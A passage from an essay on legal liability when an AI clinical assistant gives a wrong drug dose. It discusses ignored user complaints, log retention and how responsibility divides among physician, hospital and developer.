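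In Britain, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers strictly liable for defective products, but it is unclear whether software supplied on its own is a product. The Law Commission is reviewing the Act.

### A complaint that nobody answered

Suppose that, three months before the injury, a pharmacist gave a similar answer a thumbs-down and wrote, "Ignores kidney function. Enoxaparin dose too high." The software logged the comment, but nobody read it.

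Negligence often depends on what a defendant knew or should have known. The comment shows that a qualified employee had identified the fault, named the drug and explained the danger, which makes it harder for the hospital to describe the wrong dose as an unforeseeable error by a tool that usually worked. If the developer received a copy, the patient could also use the comment against the developer.

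The patient's lawyers would still have to show that responding to the pharmacist's complaint would have prevented the injury. Three months was ample time if the hospital could have switched off dosing advice in a day. The complaint would be much weaker evidence if the pharmacist had written only "bad answer", or if a review would have found a different fault.

A hospital that received about 20 negative ratings a month, as Saint-Luc did, could not convincingly argue that it had too many complaints to read them all. An unread complaint would also suggest that a hospital using the in-house route had not reviewed clinical experience as that route requires.

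The same log could help the hospital but be used against the physician. It might show that the answer included a warning about kidney function, that the physician never opened the linked blood test, or that the physician signed only four seconds after the suggestion appeared. It might also show that the software never sent the kidney result to the model, which would shift scrutiny back to whoever built the retrieval system.

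US law protects some safety reports from use in court if a hospital prepares them for an approved patient safety organisation. An ordinary comment stored in a chat tool's log probably falls outside that protection. Having no comment box, as a hospital's lawyers might therefore prefer, would be bad for patients and for the hospital's legal position. A claimant could argue that the lack of any way to report errors was itself negligent, and the hospital would lose its evidence of faults it had found and repaired.

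Deleting logs early carries a similar risk. The AI Act's minimum retention period of six months is much shorter than the three years patients in England usually have to start a claim, counted from when they learn of the injury and its likely cause. Data protection law discourages keeping records indefinitely, so a reasonable policy would be to keep logs relevant to serious complaints for as long as a claim is possible and delete routine ones sooner.

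### Who should be responsible?

There is a good case for holding the clinician responsible. The clinician can examine the patient, reject the suggestion and ask a colleague, and the prospect of a claim gives them a reason to check. Patients also benefit from having one identifiable person in charge. Griot and colleagues say that Saint-Luc's assistant is optional and does not change clinical responsibilities, and the FDA's fourth criterion depends on a professional who can judge for themselves.

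But a duty to check is fair only if checking could have revealed the error. Even experienced clinicians accept some wrong suggestions, and the anaesthetist could not have found a missing letter by rereading the answer. Hospitals and developers may also spend too little on safety if physicians bear the cost of every error once they sign.

Hospitals choose the tool, connect it to the record, decide how much time staff have and can see complaints from every ward. They can also insure against losses more easily than one physician can. The main objection to holding hospitals liable is that they can't inspect or repair a supplier's model, and small hospitals might avoid useful tools if they had to pay for faults they couldn't find. Developers can find and fix such faults for all their customers at once, but they can reasonably object to paying for harm caused by a hospital's faulty data connection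 or by a use they had prohibited.

It makes most sense to assign responsibility according to who could have prevented the error with reasonable effort. In the enoxaparin case, the physician should bear a substantial share, because the relevant test result was in the chart and the rule is well known. The hospital should also bear a large share if it ignored the pharmacist. If the model received the kidney result and regularly failed to account for such results, the developer should bear some responsibility too. In the clopidogrel case, the anaesthetist would have a much better defence, and most of the responsibility would lie with whoever failed to connect the outside records or to warn him that they were missing.

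Contracts can change how liability is divided between the supplier and the hospital. A supplier may limit its liability to a year's fees or require the hospital to cover any claims. Such terms don't normally remove an injured patient's right to sue the supplier, but the hospital may end up paying. Before signing, a hospital should therefore negotiate access to logs, notice of updates and who pays for model errors.

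A patient may also wait years for compensation while three defendants blame one another. Belgium has a public fund that compensates patients for sufficiently serious medical accidents even when nobody was at fault. A similar fund for injuries involving AI would pay patients sooner, but it would need to recover money from negligent hospitals and developers. Otherwise, they would have less reason to respond to later complaints.
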